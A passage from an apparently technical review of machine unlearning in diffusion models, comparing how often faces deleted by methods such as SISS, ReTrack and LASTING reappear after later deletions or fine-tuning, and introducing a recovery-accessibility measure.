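ReTrack had the highest final success here, after losing half of its deletions on faces. LASTING had a slightly lower reappearance rate, but the difference is too small to rank them, with 3 returns among 51 initial successes for LASTING and 4 among 58 for ReTrack. The sequence was also only 30 images long, and on faces ReTrack's deletions lasted fairly well until somewhere between the 200th and 300th. SISS, by contrast, lost a larger share of its deletions after 30 images here than after 300 faces.

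The final CLIP-IQA quality score in this test was 0.37 for SISS, 0.62 for ReTrack and 0.66 for LASTING. These scores are of limited use because each comes from 32 pictures for the last image deleted and doesn't measure what happened to the model's other pictures.

### Recovery accessibility

Kim and colleagues suggest that a deletion can raise the denoising loss on the exact forget image while leaving slightly altered versions of it easy to denoise. Later updates might then restore the original through these altered versions. To measure this, they freeze the model right after a deletion and search for the small pixel change $\delta$ that makes the image easiest to denoise. They limit the change to 4 levels per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, so the altered image looks the same to a person.

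Let $L_i(\delta)$ be the denoising loss on the altered image, averaged over ten fixed combinations of timestep and noise, and let $\hat\delta$ be the best change that the search finds. Recovery accessibility is the relative drop in the loss:

$$\text{RecAccess}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{L_i(0) - L_i(\hat\delta)}{L_i(0)}\right)$$

If the loss is 0.040 on the deleted image and 0.030 on its easiest neighbour, recovery accessibility is 0.25. Most faces score far below this. After SISS, the average over 300 faces was 0.05, and the 15 highest-scoring faces accounted for more than half of the total.

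Faces with higher recovery accessibility were more likely to return. Kim and colleagues followed each successfully deleted face through the next 30 deletions and recorded its highest similarity score. The table shows the rank correlation between this highest similarity score and recovery accessibility, before and after controlling for similarity right after deletion. The last column gives the chance that a returning face had higher recovery accessibility than one that did not return, where 50% would mean no predictive value.

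| Method | Correlation | Correlation after the control | Correct ranking of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 0.45 | 0.23 | 71% |
| ReTrack | 0.44 | 0.38 | 75% |
| EraseDiff | 0.53 | 0.53 | 74% |
| Khalafi and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.35 | 67% |

The measure therefore provides some information that the ordinary test does not, though less for SISS than for the other methods. Developers cannot use it to predict which deletions will fail, because it is too imprecise.

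The correlation doesn't show that easy neighbours cause the return, because some other property of a face could produce both. For example, a face that resembles many retain images might have easy neighbours because the model has learned a lot about similar faces. Later training on those similar faces could also bring the deleted face back directly. Testing the causal claim requires lowering recovery accessibility and checking whether fewer faces return.

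### How LASTING works

LASTING makes that change by applying the forget loss to the easiest neighbour instead of the original image. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a timestep and noise, and keep them fixed for the rest of the step.
2. Starting from the forget image, compute how the denoising loss depends on each pixel. Move every pixel value by half a level in the direction that lowers the loss.
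3. Repeat this eight times, keeping every value within 4 levels of the original.
4. Put the altered image in place of the forget image in the ascent term of SISS, and leave the retain term as it was.
5. Update the model's weights, then start a new search from the original image.

If $g_R$ is the gradient from the retain term and $g_F$ the gradient of the denoising loss on the altered image $\tilde a$, the combined gradient is

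$$g = g_R - \kappa\,\frac{g_F}{\lVert g_F\rVert}$$

where $\kappa$ fixes the length of the forget part. The search has to run again at every step because raising the loss on one neighbour may leave another one easier. This makes LASTING slow. It took 960 seconds for each face, compared with 258 for SISS, so 300 deletions would take about 80 hours instead of 21.

LASTING reduced average recovery accessibility from 0.050 to 0.031, and fewer faces returned. This is stronger evidence for the causal account than the correlation is. Kim and colleagues also tested two other ways of altering the forget image, random changes of the same size and a search for the hardest neighbour, in single runs of 200 deletions. Reappearance rates were 23.7% and 37.2% respectively, compared with 2.5% for LASTING and 5.5% for ordinary SISS. The direction of the search therefore matters, not just the fact that the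 image is altered.

Extra computation does not explain the benefit either. Kim and colleagues ran SISS for nearly four times as many steps, to match the computation used by LASTING. Similarity right after deletion fell to 0.07, the lowest of any run, but 31% of the faces had returned after 300 deletions. The longer runs may have contributed to this, because each deleted face went through nearly four times as many later updates.

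LASTING's reappearance rate with a single search step fits this account less well. It was 31.8%, much higher than the rate for SISS with no search. The rate was 2.3% with eight steps and 4.4% with twelve. Kim and colleagues chose eight steps using the same 300 faces as in the main comparison, which gave LASTING an advantage over methods run with their recommended settings. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because LASTING also had low rates on the two other sets of faces.

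### Ordinary fine-tuning after a deletion

Besides deleting more images, developers fine-tune models to improve them or teach them new subjects, and users do the same with models they download. Several studies have found that this fine-tuning can bring back removed content even when the new data does not contain it.

The closest evidence for individual images comes from classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues removed unusual photographs of aeroplanes from a CIFAR-10 classifier using a range of methods, including NegGrad+. Accuracy on those photographs was about 50% after unlearning and rose to nearly 100% after further training on the retain set alone. A classifier retrained without the photographs stayed at 50% after the same further training. This rules out the repair explanation, because the retain set alone was not enough for a new classifier to learn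 the correct labels.

Siddiqui and colleagues found that deletions lasted longer when unlearning had moved the weights further from their original values. This is a problem for methods that protect image quality with short, gentle runs, because those runs leave the weights close to where they started. But distance can't be the only factor, because more faces returned after the longer SISS runs than after the standard ones, even though the longer runs presumably moved the weights further.

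The evidence from diffusion models concerns concepts and classes, not single training images. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) removed celebrities, objects and other content from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, then fine-tuned the models on other content of the same kind. With the concept version of EraseDiff, a detector recognised the removed celebrities in none of the pictures before fine-tuning and in 69% afterwards. With UCE, which calculates new values for certain weights directly instead of training them, the rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.4%.

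Suriyakumar and colleagues also analysed a linear diffusion model and found that removed content returns to some degree whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap with the directions that represented it. The same kind of overlap lets gradient ascent on one face damage others, so such overlap would be hard to avoid when removing single faces.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, likewise report that removed concepts return after fine-tuning, even with unrelated prompts. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, study classes and visual features and attribute the problem to two parts of the usual objective. The forget loss never settles at a minimum, and the retain loss keeps the weights near their original values. They propose training the model to memorise replacement images instead.

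The single-image results give that proposal mixed support. ReTrack and Prompt-Free both train the model towards a replacement, yet about half of the faces they deleted came back. On Stable Diffusion, however, both kept more images deleted than SISS did.

### What a reference model might change

Kim and colleagues did not test DPO or KTO, and Park and Park used them to delete only six faces, far too few to reveal the kind of failure ReTrack showed after 200. We can therefore only infer from the formulas how long deletions made with DPO or KTO would last.

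A developer handling a series of deletion requests could keep the original model as the reference throughout, or replace it with the updated model after each deletion. In either case, the loss for a new request includes only the new image to forget and some images to retain. It has no term for images deleted earlier, so the choice of reference would not by itself stop them from returning.

The choice of reference model would matter if the developer kept the earlier forget images and included them in later runs. With the original model as the reference and $\beta = 1$, DPO's weight on a well-forgotten image is 0.007 at a gap of 5. If later updates reduced the gap to 1, the weight would rise to 0.27, and ascent on that image would become almost 40 times as strong. With an updated reference, the gap would restart at zero after every request, so DPO would apply ascent at half strength to images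 the model had already forgotten, which risks over-forgetting.

If the developer adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference, as DUO does for predictions on pure noise, the penalty would pull the model towards the original one, which retains what it learned from every deleted image. The developer would also have to store the original model and the deleted images for as long as deletion requests kept arriving. Someone who had asked for their photograph to be erased could reasonably object to the developer keeping both.
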